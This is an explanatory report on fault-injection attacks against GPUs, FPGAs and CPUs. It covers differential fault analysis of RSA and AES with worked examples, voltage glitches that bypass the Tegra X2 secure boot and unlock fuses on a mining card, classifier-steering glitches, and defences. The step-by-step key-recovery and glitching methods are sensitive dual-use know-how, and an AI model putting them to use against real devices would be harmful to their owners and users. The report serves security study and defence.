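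The same approach would be hard to carry out through a GPU's driver. Comparing ten scores takes far less than a millisecond, and some programs do it on the CPU, where disturbing the GPU has no effect.

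## Attacks on encryption running on GPUs

Wang and Oswald note that random errors, which neural networks usually tolerate, are highly effective against encryption algorithms. An attacker also has more to gain from attacking encryption, because comparing a wrong output with the right one sometimes lets them calculate the secret key. They can then read everything encrypted with that key, even after the voltage has returned to normal.

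### How one wrong signature reveals an RSA key

In 1997, Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed that an incorrect signature from faulty hardware can reveal the private key in RSA, a widely used system for digital signatures. An RSA signer chooses two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N along with a number e. The system is secure only if nobody else can work out p and q from N. A valid signature s on a message m satisfies

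s^e mod N = m

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but small numbers show how the attack works. Let p = 11, q = 13, N = 143 and e = 7, and let the message be 5.

Signing software usually saves time by calculating the signature separately modulo p and modulo q, then combining the halves. Here the correct halves are 4 (modulo 11) and 8 (modulo 13). The only number below 143 that leaves both remainders is 125, so the signature is 125. Anyone can check it with the public numbers, since 125⁷ mod 143 = 5.

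Suppose a fault changes the second half from 8 to 9. The software combines 4 and 9 and releases the signature 48. The attacker checks it and gets

48⁷ mod 143 = 126

instead of 5. The half modulo 11 was correct, so 126 and 5 still leave the same remainder when divided by 11, and their difference is a multiple of 11. It is not a multiple of 13, because that half was wrong. The greatest common divisor therefore gives away a secret factor:

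gcd(126 − 5, 143) = gcd(121, 143) = 11

Dividing 143 by 11 gives the other factor, 13, and from the two factors the attacker can calculate the private key.

Any of the 12 possible wrong remainders modulo 13 would have revealed the same factor, so a flip in the lowest bit is as useful as an inverted byte. One half has to be correct, because if both are wrong, the greatest common divisor is 1 and the attacker learns nothing. The attacker also needs to know the exact number that was signed, and some signature schemes prevent this by mixing in random data.

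### How a late error reveals an AES key

Attackers use differential fault analysis against AES because it has no secret factors to find. In the basic procedure, which Nagpal (2024) teaches at Graz University of Technology, they encrypt the same data twice, once with a fault, and use the difference between the outputs to recover the key.

AES arranges 16 bytes of data in a four-by-four grid and processes them in rounds. The version with a 128-bit key uses ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, shifts the rows, mixes the four bytes in each column, and combines the result with a round key derived from the main key. The last round skips the column mixing. The steps and the S-box are public, and only the keys are secret.

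Lu (2019), in *Attacking Hardware AES with DFA*, explains what happens if one byte goes wrong just before the mixing step in the second-to-last round. The mixing spreads the error to all four bytes of the column in fixed proportions. If the error is ε, the four differences are, for example,

2ε, ε, ε, 3ε

in the special arithmetic that AES uses. The last round moves these bytes to known positions but does not mix them again. Exactly four of the 16 output bytes are therefore wrong, and each of them depends on a single byte of the last round key.

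The attacker guesses those four key bytes, undoes the last round for both the correct and the faulty output, and checks whether the differences fit the pattern. A wrong guess gives differences that look random, because the S-box scrambles them. There are about 4.3 billion possible guesses. The error can be in any of four positions and take any of 255 values, so 4 × 255 = 1,020 patterns are acceptable out of roughly 4.2 billion. The number of guesses that pass is about

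4.3 billion × 1,020 / 4.2 billion ≈ 1,000

A second, different error in the same column nearly always eliminates all but the correct candidate for the corresponding part of the round key. The attacker repeats this for the other three columns to get the whole round key, then works backwards to the main key.

The number of faulty outputs an attack needs depends on where the errors occur and what the attacker knows about them. Giraud (2003), in *DFA on AES*, needed fewer than 250 faulty outputs with errors that changed a whole byte, and carried out the attack on a smart card. Lu cites an attack of the kind described above that needed fewer than 50. Another attack needs only two faulty outputs and the correct output if the error occurs one round earlier. The error then spreads to all four columns, so it gives information about all 16 key bytes.

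Lu used this last method on Sony's PlayStation Vita, a handheld games console whose AES circuit contains keys that software can use but not read. He caused glitches with external equipment and recovered 278 keys of 256 bits each, using about 500 core-hours of computing.

His main difficulty was that many errors missed the right round or hit more than one byte. An error in the right place makes all 16 output bytes wrong, but an earlier error does too, so he could not tell from the output which errors were useful. He therefore tried the analysis on every pair of faulty outputs and discarded the pairs that gave no solution. 100 outputs, for instance, give only 4,950 pairs.

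This matters for GPUs, where faults caused through the driver are hard to aim. *Voltage regulator assisted lightweight countermeasure against fault injection attacks* (2020) states that a successful attack needs controllable and reproducible errors. Lu's glitches were fairly well controlled, but his results suggest an attacker can compensate for some imprecision by collecting more outputs.

### The 2020 attack on an AMD card

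Sabbagh, Fei and Kaeli's original overdrive attack targeted AES running on an AMD Polaris GPU. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the attack used AMD's own management software to set the voltage and frequency and to time the change. The attacker could therefore choose when and how strongly to disturb the GPU, but not which byte would be faulty.

Mahmoud and colleagues report that the resulting faults could be used for differential fault analysis. Neither their survey nor the one by Wang and Oswald gives the number of faulty outputs the attack needed or the portion of the key the researchers recovered.

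A rough calculation suggests that an attacker would need only about 140 errors on average. If each error changes one byte and is equally likely to occur in any of the ten rounds, about one error in ten would produce the recognisable pattern of four wrong bytes. The attacker would need an average of about 14 such errors to get two in every column.

A GPU could produce these faulty blocks quickly because it encrypts many 16-byte blocks in parallel. A one-megabyte file has more than 60,000 blocks, so if one block in 1,000 contained a single-byte error, two or three runs would be enough. Real errors would probably be harder to use. Some would change several bytes or crash the kernel, and others would corrupt the calculation of the round keys, which would interfere with the simple analysis. Lu suspected that round-key errors were affecting his attack on encryption on the Vita, and the problem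 largely disappeared when he attacked decryption instead.

The attacker also needs a correct output to compare with each faulty one. Many modern ways of using AES add a fresh value to every message, so encrypting the same file twice gives unrelated outputs. Decrypting the same file twice would avoid this problem. Some versions of the analysis also use only faulty outputs, though they usually need more of them.

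The experiment matters mainly for confidential computing, because on an ordinary machine an attacker with this much control could probably read the key directly from memory.

### Whether it would work on ordinary code

The Tel Aviv researchers who measured byte flips on an overclocked Nvidia card cite as a limitation of the 2020 attack that it relied on instrumented AES code, meaning code with additions made for an experiment. How much this weakens the result depends on what the additions did. A marker showing when a round begins would save the attacker some guesswork, while a pause that held the kernel in the right round as the voltage changed would do the hardest part of the attack for them. No real encryption program would include such a pause.

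Without such help, an attacker could hardly target a single round. A GPU thread can probably finish all ten rounds in microseconds, while the finest timing steps in *Lightning* were a millisecond long. The attacker would instead have to keep the card at an unsafe setting throughout a long encryption job and pick out the useful errors afterwards. That could work if the errors were rare and mostly confined to one byte, but nobody has published a demonstration on unmodified GPU code.

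The Tel Aviv researchers suggest that byte flips might make instrumentation unnecessary and reduce the number of messages needed. The second suggestion is easier to support, because if the attacker knows that an error inverted all eight bits, ε has only one possible value instead of 255. A single faulty output then leaves about 20 possible combinations of the four key bytes instead of about 1,000. The earlier formula gives only four, but that is an average over random outputs. Swapping the correct and faulty bytes leaves their difference unchanged, so at least two values of each key byte always fit the true error, and at least 2⁴ = 16 combinations remain.

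But knowing what an error looks like does not let an attacker place it in the right round. The byte flips also seemed to come from the path between the memory and the cores, whereas an AES kernel can keep its working data in registers for all ten rounds. A flip in the input data would make the GPU correctly encrypt the wrong message, which reveals nothing about the key. A flip in a lookup table or a round key read from memory would be more useful to the attacker, if it came late enough. The measurements were also made on an Nvidia card, and the errors on the AMD card may have looked quite different.

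### RSA on GPUs

No one is known to have extracted an RSA key from a GPU with a voltage or clock fault. Qiu and colleagues suggest that GPU-accelerated AES and RSA could be vulnerable to *Lightning*, but they base this on earlier attacks on CPUs and did not test it.

The CPU evidence is weaker for RSA than for AES. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) gives VoltJockey's success rates on a phone as 2.2% for recovering an AES key and 4.6% for its attack on RSA. The RSA attack corrupted a signature check so that the phone would load an unsigned program. It did not reveal a private key, so it provides little evidence about whether the calculation with 11 and 13 would work on a real GPU.

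In theory, RSA signing should be easier to attack than AES because the timing matters less. For a 2,048-bit key, each half of the signature takes around three million 32-bit multiplications, and an error in almost any of them is enough for the attack. However, the other half must stay correct, which is difficult because a GPU may calculate both halves at the same time, and a disturbance that causes too many errors would spoil both.

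### How often GPUs handle secret keys

These attacks matter only if GPUs handle keys worth stealing, and there is little evidence on how often they do. Researchers have written fast versions of AES and RSA for GPUs, but modern CPUs have built-in AES instructions, so sending data to the GPU only for encryption often saves no time. Much of the cryptographic work done on GPUs, such as mining cryptocurrency and guessing passwords, is hashing that uses no secret key belonging to the GPU's owner.

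*Side-Channel Analysis and Resiliency Targeting Accelerators* (Kaeli and Fei, 2019) justifies studying attacks on GPU encryption by pointing to drones and smart electricity grids, which use GPUs for real-time work. This use is a reason to be careful, but it does not show that those systems encrypt data on their GPUs.

There are other reasons to keep keys off a GPU. *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (2017) examined a proposal to use separate graphics cards as secure co-processors and found that its security guarantees did not hold on the cards tested. Mahmoud and colleagues describe an attack that extracted the last AES round key from an Nvidia Tesla card by measuring its power use, without inducing faults.

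Confidential computing may make keys on GPUs more common. Wang and Oswald note that most such designs encrypt and authenticate data moving between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU therefore needs its own key, either in dedicated circuits or in a kernel that decrypts the data. An attacker who recovered this key could read the data in transit, including a customer's inputs and model weights. It is an open question whether driver-controlled faults could affect the dedicated circuits.

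### Checking results before releasing them

A signer can counter the RSA attack by verifying each signature before releasing it. In the example, the signer would calculate 48⁷ mod 143, get 126 instead of 5, and discard the signature. Verification is much faster than signing because the public exponent is small. With a 2,048-bit key and the usual exponent of 65,537, it adds roughly 2% to the arithmetic. The check should run on the CPU, since the unstable GPU could also get the check wrong.

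For AES, the program can encrypt everything twice and release the output only if the results match. This roughly doubles the work, but it catches a random error unless the same error happens in both runs. Checking a small sample might be enough to detect that a classifier has failed, but it would not protect a key, because the attacker may need only a few faulty blocks that went unchecked.

A skilled attacker may be able to cause the same error twice. Mahmoud and colleagues describe an experiment on a small processor in which clock glitches caused faults that got past duplicated and triplicated instructions. The researchers used these faults to break a version of another cipher, LED, that was designed to resist faults. Repeating the same error would be much harder with a GPU's coarse voltage controls, particularly if the two encryptions run at different times.

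Encrypting twice also fails to catch an error in stored data that both runs use, such as the S-box table. Rowhammer can cause lasting errors of this kind in GPU memory, and The Hacker News (2026) reports on GPUBreach, a recent Rowhammer attack. Doing the second encryption on the CPU, with its own copy of the key and tables, would catch these errors, but then using the GPU would save the CPU no work.

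Even when a device discards a wrong result, the attacker can tell that the fault changed something. In safe-error analysis, the attacker deduces parts of a key from whether each fault affected the result, without seeing a faulty output. The method usually requires precisely targeted faults, so it is a greater concern for smart cards than for a GPU disturbed through its driver.

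## Physical glitching and power-hungry workloads

An attacker with physical access to a card can disturb it for far less than a millisecond, the finest timing step in *Lightning*. A tenant has no such access and can disturb the voltage only through the current their own programs draw.

### How a glitch acts on a chip

A brief drop in the supply voltage has the same effect as undervolting, but only while the drop lasts. When the voltage recovers, the chip keeps computing with any wrong values it stored during the drop.

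A clock glitch gives the gates less time to finish without changing their speed. Suppose the clock edges are normally 505 picoseconds apart, as on the RTX 3090 in the earlier example, and one edge comes 150 picoseconds early. A path that takes 380 picoseconds then has only 355, so it fails in that cycle and works again in the next.

An electromagnetic pulse can disturb a chip without electrical contact because its rapidly changing magnetic field induces voltages in loops in the chip's wiring. The field weakens quickly with distance, so a pulse can disturb one part of the chip without affecting the rest. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) states that electromagnetic and laser attacks can target a specific part of a chip very accurately, but that voltage glitching needs simpler equipment.

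### Why attackers aim at start-up and security checks

A neural network can tolerate many errors, but a security check usually depends on one decision, which a single error can reverse. When a secure device starts, its first program checks the signature on the next program before running it. The check typically ends with an instruction that jumps to an error routine if the signature is bad. If a glitch makes the processor skip that jump, the unsigned program runs as though it had passed.

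Start-up code is also more predictable than arithmetic on a busy GPU. One processor core runs a short, fixed program before an operating system is running that could interrupt it. On a GPU, thousands of threads compete for the same circuits, so the timing varies slightly between runs. Bittner and colleagues point out that start-up timing varies too, because the phase-locked loops that produce the clock take a varying time to settle.

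An attacker can tolerate many failures because they can reset the device and try again. On average, a glitch that works 1% of the time succeeds at least twice a second if it is tried hundreds of times a second, whereas one that works 10% of the time but is tried only three times a second succeeds about once every three seconds.

Some early examples of physical glitching were attacks on games consoles. Attackers found that a very short reset pulse did not fully reset the Xbox 360's processor, and used this to skip a signature check. Others glitched the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch, to make it skip the instruction that hides its start-up code from later programs.

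### The hidden bootloader in Nvidia's Tegra X2

Bittner and colleagues wanted to know whether the Tegra X2, the X1's successor, had the same weakness. The chip combines several processors and a GPU, and Tesla's autopilot and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system have used it. A small boot processor starts first and runs code that Nvidia built permanently into the chip.

In the readable part of that code, the researchers found a second bootloader, which Nvidia uses for testing. It accepts a program over a serial connection and runs it with the highest privileges. It verifies only a simple checksum, which can catch transmission errors but does not show who wrote the program. Nvidia disables this bootloader in shipped products with fuses, one-time switches on the chip that record permanent settings. The boot processor reads the fuses at each start and normally skips the test bootloader.

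A brief drop in supply voltage could make the boot processor take the wrong branch at this point. An automated search took about eight hours to produce its first two successes. After the researchers narrowed the search, the attack reliably worked in under ten seconds, and usually in under two.

The researchers then ran their own program at this level, copied out the protected start-up code and secret keys, and decrypted the next stage of Nvidia's boot software. An attacker could also replace the device's software with their own. The effect ends when the device restarts, but a small implant could repeat the glitch each time. A group called Team Xecuter had already made such an implant for the Nintendo Switch. The researchers worked on a developer kit rather than a car.

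The attack did not disturb the X2 GPU's separate power supply, and no neural network gave a wrong answer. But an attacker who controls the start-up process also controls the software that runs afterwards, and could replace a network's weights. This would be far more reliable than causing random errors in the network's arithmetic.

Nvidia reproduced the experiment and confirmed that fault injection affects the X2 and earlier Tegra chips. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. For existing devices, it suggested making the power supply lines harder to reach, for example with epoxy or metal shielding. The researchers had seen leaked start-up code for a revised X1. That code already included software defences, most of which the X2 lacks.

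### An 8 GB mining card that reports 80 GB

The A100 uses a die (a piece of silicon) that Nvidia calls GA100. Nvidia has sold this die in almost 20 products, with different parts disabled in each, and fuses record which parts are off. Ernicke explains in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that chipmakers disable defective parts so they can still sell the chip, but also disable working parts to keep cheaper products separate from expensive ones.

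The CMP 170HX, which Nvidia introduced in 2021 for mining Ethereum, is an extreme case. One version contains about 80 GB of memory but makes only 8 GB available. In *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (2026), an engineer who publishes as Kate describes how she gained access to all of it. Before her work, a modified driver could make 64 GB usable.

*NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how a brief voltage drop at start-up makes the fuse controller misread some of its settings, including those that restrict changes to the fuses. This allows permanent changes to the fuses, even though the glitch is temporary.

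Kate criticises Nvidia's fuse design because blowing certain fuses on the GA100 grants more access. Nobody can practically restore a blown fuse, so in a secure design, blowing one should only add restrictions. With that design, someone who gained the ability to blow fuses could still damage the card but could not unlock it this way.

Nine of the ten cards Ernicke examined had 80 GB of usable memory, and the tenth had 64 GB. She says she confirmed this with extensive memory reads and writes and by running real AI software. She needed these tests because a card can report memory that does not work. Popular AI describes an experimental driver setting that makes the 10 GB version of the card report 80 GB, but programs hung or produced errors when they used more than about 40 GB.

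Other owners have since unlocked 80 GB on the 8 GB version, according to Popular AI, while some attempts failed during fuse writing. Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, warns that a mistake can permanently ruin the card.

Kate also reports that her modified cards are about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100. In her test of 16-bit arithmetic, the modified card reached 85.9 trillion operations per second, 18% more than the A100's 72.5 trillion. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the claim rests on a single benchmark. The test did not measure how fast the card runs a language model or how fast its tensor cores are, which are the GPU's dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication. Extra streaming multiprocessors probably explain most of the lead, since the tested card had 124 active, 15% more than the 108 in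 a retail A100.

Kate told Nvidia's product security team about the vulnerability before she published. She decided to make it public after another researcher found it independently.

This attack changed the chip's configuration, not a model's output. The voltage drop disturbed the fuse controller at start-up, and the card passed memory and AI tests afterwards. The attack let an owner get around the maker's restrictions and did not target another user. The weakness could still matter for security, because Nvidia also uses fuses for security features, and Kate says the attack lets someone blow any fuse they choose.

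In the November 2026 preprint *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues report that electromagnetic pulses on Nvidia Jetson boards changed the behaviour of small language models and of a robot arm.

### How precisely a clock glitch can choose the answer

Attackers have had more control over a network's answer on FPGAs. In *Derailed*, Ordoñez and Yang ran three 1,000-class image classifiers on an FPGA accelerator and glitched its clock for a few cycles while it calculated the last layer. The accelerator calculates the class scores in order, up to 16 at a time, so the glitch's timing determines which scores go wrong.

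Within the affected group, some scores rise and others fall. A lower score usually makes no difference, because the correct class is rarely in the group. But if one score rises far enough, the network chooses that class whatever the image shows. The attack worked best when the accelerator calculated 16 scores at once, probably because a large rise was then more likely.

The attack sent 93% of images to the chosen group of classes with ResNet50, 92% with MobileNetV2 and 81% with InceptionV1. A random guess would fall in a given group of 16 classes 1.6% of the time. The attackers chose the group but not the class within it, which is less than the arbitrary control of outputs claimed in the paper's subtitle. Choosing the group may still be enough for some purposes, because neighbouring classes in this dataset are often related. A group might consist entirely of dog breeds, for example.

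The attackers did not need to know the network's structure or weights, but they did need to see its answers to many images. To time the glitches, the experiments relied on a signal that the accelerator sent to the glitch circuit at the start of each classification. The paper suggests that a real attacker could instead detect the start from the chip's power use.

In the single-glitch attack by Malik and colleagues, the attacker chooses a class that the network will fail to report, but not the answer it gives instead. The glitch makes the final comparison of scores skip that class. In the earlier example, where "7" scored 9.1 and "1" scored 6.3, skipping "7" would make the network answer "1" if 6.3 was the next highest score.

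The attack succeeded 80–87% of the time for the chosen class and did not cause errors in the others. Reported accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. The two lower figures are exactly 87 and 80 percentage points below 94.7%, so they probably cover only images of the chosen class. The network recognises ten digits, so if the other nine were unaffected, accuracy over all images would fall by only eight or nine points.

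Both attacks depend on the accelerator performing the same steps in the same order for every input. A GPU usually spreads the class scores over many cores, so targeting particular classes would be much harder.

### Whether a neighbour's workload can cause faults

On FPGAs shared by several users, researchers have used the current drawn by one user's circuit to cause faults in another's. Each user loads their own circuit into a separate region, but the regions share a power supply.

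Boutros tested the idea in 2020 on an Intel Stratix 10, a large datacentre FPGA. The victim's region first held simple test circuits that detect late signals. The attacker's circuits caused late signals at clock speeds that Intel's design software rated safe. Physically separating the two regions reduced the number of errors but did not eliminate them.

Some of the attacking circuits used clock gating, an ordinary power-saving technique that turns off the clock to idle parts of a chip. These circuits would pass the scans that cloud providers run on customers' designs to find known malicious circuits. A customer could also cause the same disturbance by accident. Another circuit, which the scans can detect, crashed the whole board when it filled more than about 38% of the chip.

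The victim's region then ran an image classifier, MobileNet, on 50,000 photographs. At the rated clock speed, even the strongest attack did not change the classifier's accuracy. The attack only reduced how far the classifier could be overclocked without losing accuracy, from 27–31% to as little as 18%. A user who had already overclocked it by 25% could therefore have lost accuracy when the attack began.

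Some networks have held up less well. Ordoñez and Yang cite *DeepStrike*, an attack in which a power-hungry circuit on a shared FPGA reduced a network's accuracy by up to 14%. Encryption is more vulnerable to faults than neural networks are.

In *PWNN*, Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026) attacked encryption with a circuit that implements a neural network. The network uses one-bit arithmetic and behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but specially chosen inputs make many of its gates switch together, which lowers the shared voltage. On two AMD boards, this caused errors in a neighbouring AES circuit. Under certain conditions, the attacker needed less than a second to collect the correct and faulty outputs for differential fault analysis.

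The network passed the manufacturer's design checks, which look for suspicious circuits and cannot predict the effect of every input. However, the threat model gives the attacker a good deal of access, including the ability to have the victim's circuit encrypt data, even the same data twice, and see the results.

No known demonstration on a GPU has shown one tenant's current draw causing an error in another tenant's calculation. The attack by Xu and colleagues is in some ways close to what a GPU tenant could try, because inputs trigger it after the circuit is in place. But a GPU tenant cannot add circuits and can only run programs on those the manufacturer designed, with a guardband meant to cover heavy loads.

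The simulations by Jiang and colleagues suggest that this guardband might not always be enough. Besides ordinary language models, they tested artificial workloads that a genetic algorithm had tuned to make the current swing sharply. These caused voltage droops up to twice as large as those from conventional workloads, which the researchers say exceeds critical noise margins. The result depends on the same approximate model of the A100's power network as their other estimates, and a large droop does not necessarily cause a calculation error. They also found that staggering the start of work across groups of threads reduced the worst droop by 20% without lowering throughput.

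An attacker on a shared GPU would also have to avoid crashing their own program. On a card divided between tenants, many of the cores that a fast, local droop affects could be the attacker's own. Slower droops reach the whole chip, including the attacker's part. If the tenants take turns on the GPU instead of running simultaneously, most of the disturbance will be over before the victim's work begins.

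Tenants may be able to do more harm to the power supply outside the chip. Ji, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Bit2Watt*, studied an attacker who rents many GPUs and, without special permissions, makes their power use rise and fall in a coordinated way. They simulated 1,000 GPUs on a one-megawatt local supply that got 90% of its power from sources such as solar panels. In the worst case, with all GPUs synchronised, unwanted frequency components in the current reached 46.8% of the size of the main component, and the supply became unstable.

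Ji and colleagues describe two dangers to computing: shutdowns, when protective equipment cuts the power, and data leaks through electromagnetic emissions. Silent errors are not among the dangers they describe. Their method changed a GPU's power use up to about 6,000 times a second, thousands of times slower than the resonance that Jiang and colleagues simulated inside the A100's power network.

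## Limiting who can change voltage and clock

Most attacks that corrupted calculations on GPUs changed the voltage or clock through software, so restricting the software controls would stop them. Wang and Oswald write that attackers often use physical glitching on CPUs but software controls on GPUs. The table lists four restrictions, starting with the easiest to add, and shows which attackers each would stop.

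| Restriction | Malicious host | Person with physical access | Tenant | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver settings only for administrators | No | No | Yes | Ordinary users cannot tune the card |
| Controls kept on the host | No | No | Yes | Tenants cannot save energy by tuning |
| Firmware that rejects unsafe requests | Yes, if the host cannot replace the firmware | No | Yes | No undervolting beyond the maker's limits |
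| Safe voltage and clock pairs enforced in hardware | Yes | No | Yes | The same, plus a more complex chip |

A "Yes" for a tenant means only that the tenant cannot change the voltage or clock settings. None of the four prevents a tenant's own workload from causing a voltage droop.

### Driver permissions and tenants

Letting only administrators change voltage and clock settings has almost no drawback, because the operator can still tune the card. This restriction stops a program with ordinary user rights, but not the attacker in *Lightning*, who already controls the hypervisor and its drivers.

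On a shared machine, the operator can deny tenants all access to the power controls. This wastes some energy. A program that spends much of its time waiting for memory may run nearly as fast at a lower clock speed, but only the operator can lower it, and the operator may not know what the program does.

The operator can also give each tenant a whole GPU. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a mode in which each protected virtual machine gets one GPU and a server can host several such machines. No other tenant then shares the chip, so a neighbour's current draw inside it is no longer a concern. However, even a small job occupies an entire card.

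### Why separate limits on voltage and clock fail

Firmware on the GPU can check a request after the driver passes it on. The simplest check is whether the voltage and clock speed are each within a permitted range. The following example shows why that is not enough. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier RTX 3090 calculation, including a path that takes 380 picoseconds at 1.031 V.

| Voltage | Clock speed | Time the path needs | Time available | Result |
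|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.031 V | 1,980 MHz | 380 ps | 505 ps | Correct |
| 0.75 V | 1,500 MHz | 552 ps | 667 ps | Correct |
| 0.75 V | 1,980 MHz | 552 ps | 505 ps | Too late |

A check must allow both 0.75 V and 1,980 MHz because each is part of a working setting. If it tests voltage and clock separately, it will also accept the combination in the third row.

The maker could solve this by raising the minimum voltage to the level the fastest clock needs. In the example, the minimum would then be 1.031 V, and a card running at 1,500 MHz would use almost 90% more dynamic power than it does at 0.75 V. That would defeat much of the purpose of changing the voltage.

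A better check tests whether the requested voltage is high enough for the requested clock frequency. It also has to control the order of the changes, since voltage and clock do not change at the same time. To change speed safely, the chip raises the voltage and waits for it to settle before raising the clock, and it lowers the clock before lowering the voltage.

Such a check stops a malicious host only if the host cannot remove it. Qiu and colleagues warn that a hypervisor could tamper with a check in the driver. Signed firmware is harder to tamper with because the GPU will not start a modified version. But signed firmware may still not check voltage and clock together, since a valid signature shows only who approved it. AMD's datacentre firmware, for instance, rejects requests to force the clock to its minimum or maximum, which is a different restriction from checking the two together.

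### Intel's lock and how researchers got around it

Intel's response to *Plundervolt* is the best precedent for locking these controls. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) describes two changes. Computer makers updated the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, so that it could turn off the software undervolting interface. Intel updated the processor's internal code so that remote attestation, which lets a distant customer check what hardware and software a machine is running, covers the interface. If undervolting is still possible, Intel's attestation service reports that the machine needs reconfiguring.

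The attestation matters because a dishonest operator controls the BIOS and could leave undervolting on. Even honest owners could not rely on the update alone, because two of the three main test machines used by Chen and colleagues still allowed undervolting with the latest BIOS. Dell, however, removed the feature with no way to turn it back on, so its customers lost a legitimate way to reduce power use.

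Chen and colleagues then attacked the hardware behind the interface. A separate regulator chip on the motherboard supplies the CPU's voltage and receives commands from the CPU over a data link with no cryptographic authentication. Using a device that cost about $30, the researchers sent the regulator their own commands and recovered secret keys from SGX enclaves. Intel's lock did not prevent this because the attack did not use the software interface.

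Intel replied that opening the case and tampering with the hardware was outside SGX's threat model, and that it would not address the problem further. The researchers object that cloud providers and many other researchers present SGX as protection against the provider itself, which has physical access to its own servers. The lock is still useful because it stops an attacker who has only broken into the software from undervolting the chip, but a customer who distrusts the datacentre's operators needs further protection.

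Authenticating the commands to the regulator would not be enough either, because an attacker could replace the regulator or take over its output. Putting the regulator inside the processor package makes this harder, but the package still takes its input power from outside. Intel did this in one generation of CPUs and later abandoned it. Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) add in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* that electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without going through the supply.

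The same weakness probably applies to graphics cards, because their voltage controller is also a separate part. Kate's fuse attack on the GA100 mining card shows that someone with physical access to a card can disturb its voltage regardless of what the driver permits.

### Enforcing safe pairs in hardware

Qiu and colleagues propose a table of safe voltage and frequency pairs that the GPU's circuits enforce. Software would choose a pair from the table instead of setting the two values directly. Even a host with full control of the driver could then select only pairs that the maker considers safe.

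A strict lock would not reduce the performance of a card that follows the manufacturer's voltage-frequency curve, but it would stop people from undervolting to save power. Omidi and colleagues did this on an RTX 3090 with a common overclocking program. However, the card made small errors at their setting, so people who need exact results could not get the full power saving even without a lock.

The maker could safely recover some of this saving by giving each card its own table. Cards of the same model need different voltages, so a single table has to suit the worst of them. A table based on factory measurements of each card would let the better ones run at a lower voltage. These measurements take time on the production line, and the table still needs a margin for heat and ageing.

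Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that changing the hardware is expensive and is not guaranteed to prevent faults under all working conditions. The table sets the voltage the regulator should supply, but a droop or a glitch lowers the voltage the transistors receive.

### What Nvidia's confidential computing covers

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100 but has published few technical details about it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) therefore studied it largely by intercepting messages between the driver and the card in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

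The GPU driver runs inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts. The hypervisor therefore cannot control the driver, which removes the most direct route for the attack in *Lightning*. The driver sends encrypted commands to a control processor on the GPU, so the host cannot write its own. However, Gu and colleagues found that the host may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands, because some of the data sent with them is unencrypted. They do not say whether this could affect power settings.

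The host may have other ways to change the voltage and clock. The threat model assumes that an attacker can use management tools on the host or the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for managing a server remotely. Gu and colleagues do not examine whether either can change these settings in confidential mode.

Their scan of the GPU's control registers does not settle the question either. In normal mode, about 8% of the 4.2 million locations they read returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, a firewall hid all but 1,042 of these. Nvidia publishes no full specification for the registers, so the researchers could not tell what most of the exposed ones do, and they called on the company to explain. Some might report or control power settings, though the study gives no reason to think so. The scan also only read the registers, so it does not show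 which of them the host can change.

During attestation, the GPU signs a report with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip. The report has 64 records, each containing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The customer's software compares these hashes with reference values from Nvidia. A match shows only that the GPU is genuine and is running approved firmware.

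A match does not show that the voltage will stay high enough while the customer's program runs, because the host may be able to lower it after passing the check. Gu and colleagues describe no equivalent of the undervolting status in Intel's attestation. Such a status would be useful only if it reported a lock that the host could not undo without restarting the GPU.

The threat model includes physical attackers who intercept traffic between the CPU and GPU or remove the card, but it excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. Glitching the power supply falls between these cases because it requires access to the circuit board but leaves the package intact. NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the risks that ordinary virtualisation does not address, but this does not establish whether confidential mode resists a voltage glitch.

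The CPU is another weak point, since Nvidia's system relies on it to protect the virtual machine. Buhren and colleagues glitched the security processor inside three generations of AMD server CPUs. With their final settings, the attack took an average of 13.5 minutes to succeed on the oldest and 46.5 on the newest. It let them run their own code on the security processor and extract keys that can forge the CPU's attestation reports. An attacker can use those keys remotely against other machines. Gu and colleagues tested the H100 with a later AMD processor, which the glitching study did not cover.

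NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that confidential mode runs at up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected system. The same page describes protection that spans 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. Gu and colleagues studied a single H100, so their findings may not all apply to the newer system.

### Whether a sensor would catch a glitch

A sensor on the chip can respond to low voltage whatever caused it, so it is one of the few defences that could work against physical attacks. The sensor has to be fast enough to catch a short glitch. Chen and colleagues point out that the voltage readings available on Intel CPUs update only about 1,000 times a second, so a glitch can begin and end between two readings. Enclave code also cannot trust these readings, because a hostile operating system could falsify them.

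Intel built a faster sensor into its 12th-generation Core processors. *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* (Nemiroff and Tokunaga, 2022) describes the design. At each clock edge, a flip-flop sends a signal down a chain of gates, and a second flip-flop checks at the next edge whether the signal has arrived. Intel sets the chain's length so that the signal starts arriving late before the protected circuits begin to fail. Because the sensor measures timing, it can react to a low voltage, a fast clock, an electromagnetic pulse or heat.

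Intel measures the delay on each chip at the factory and stores the right setting in fuses. The first version of the sensor missed some glitches because the threshold voltage was too low. After Intel changed the threshold, the sensor caught glitches of every length tested, with no false alarms. Riscure, an outside security laboratory, then tried voltage, clock and electromagnetic attacks, and the sensor detected every glitch that had an effect.

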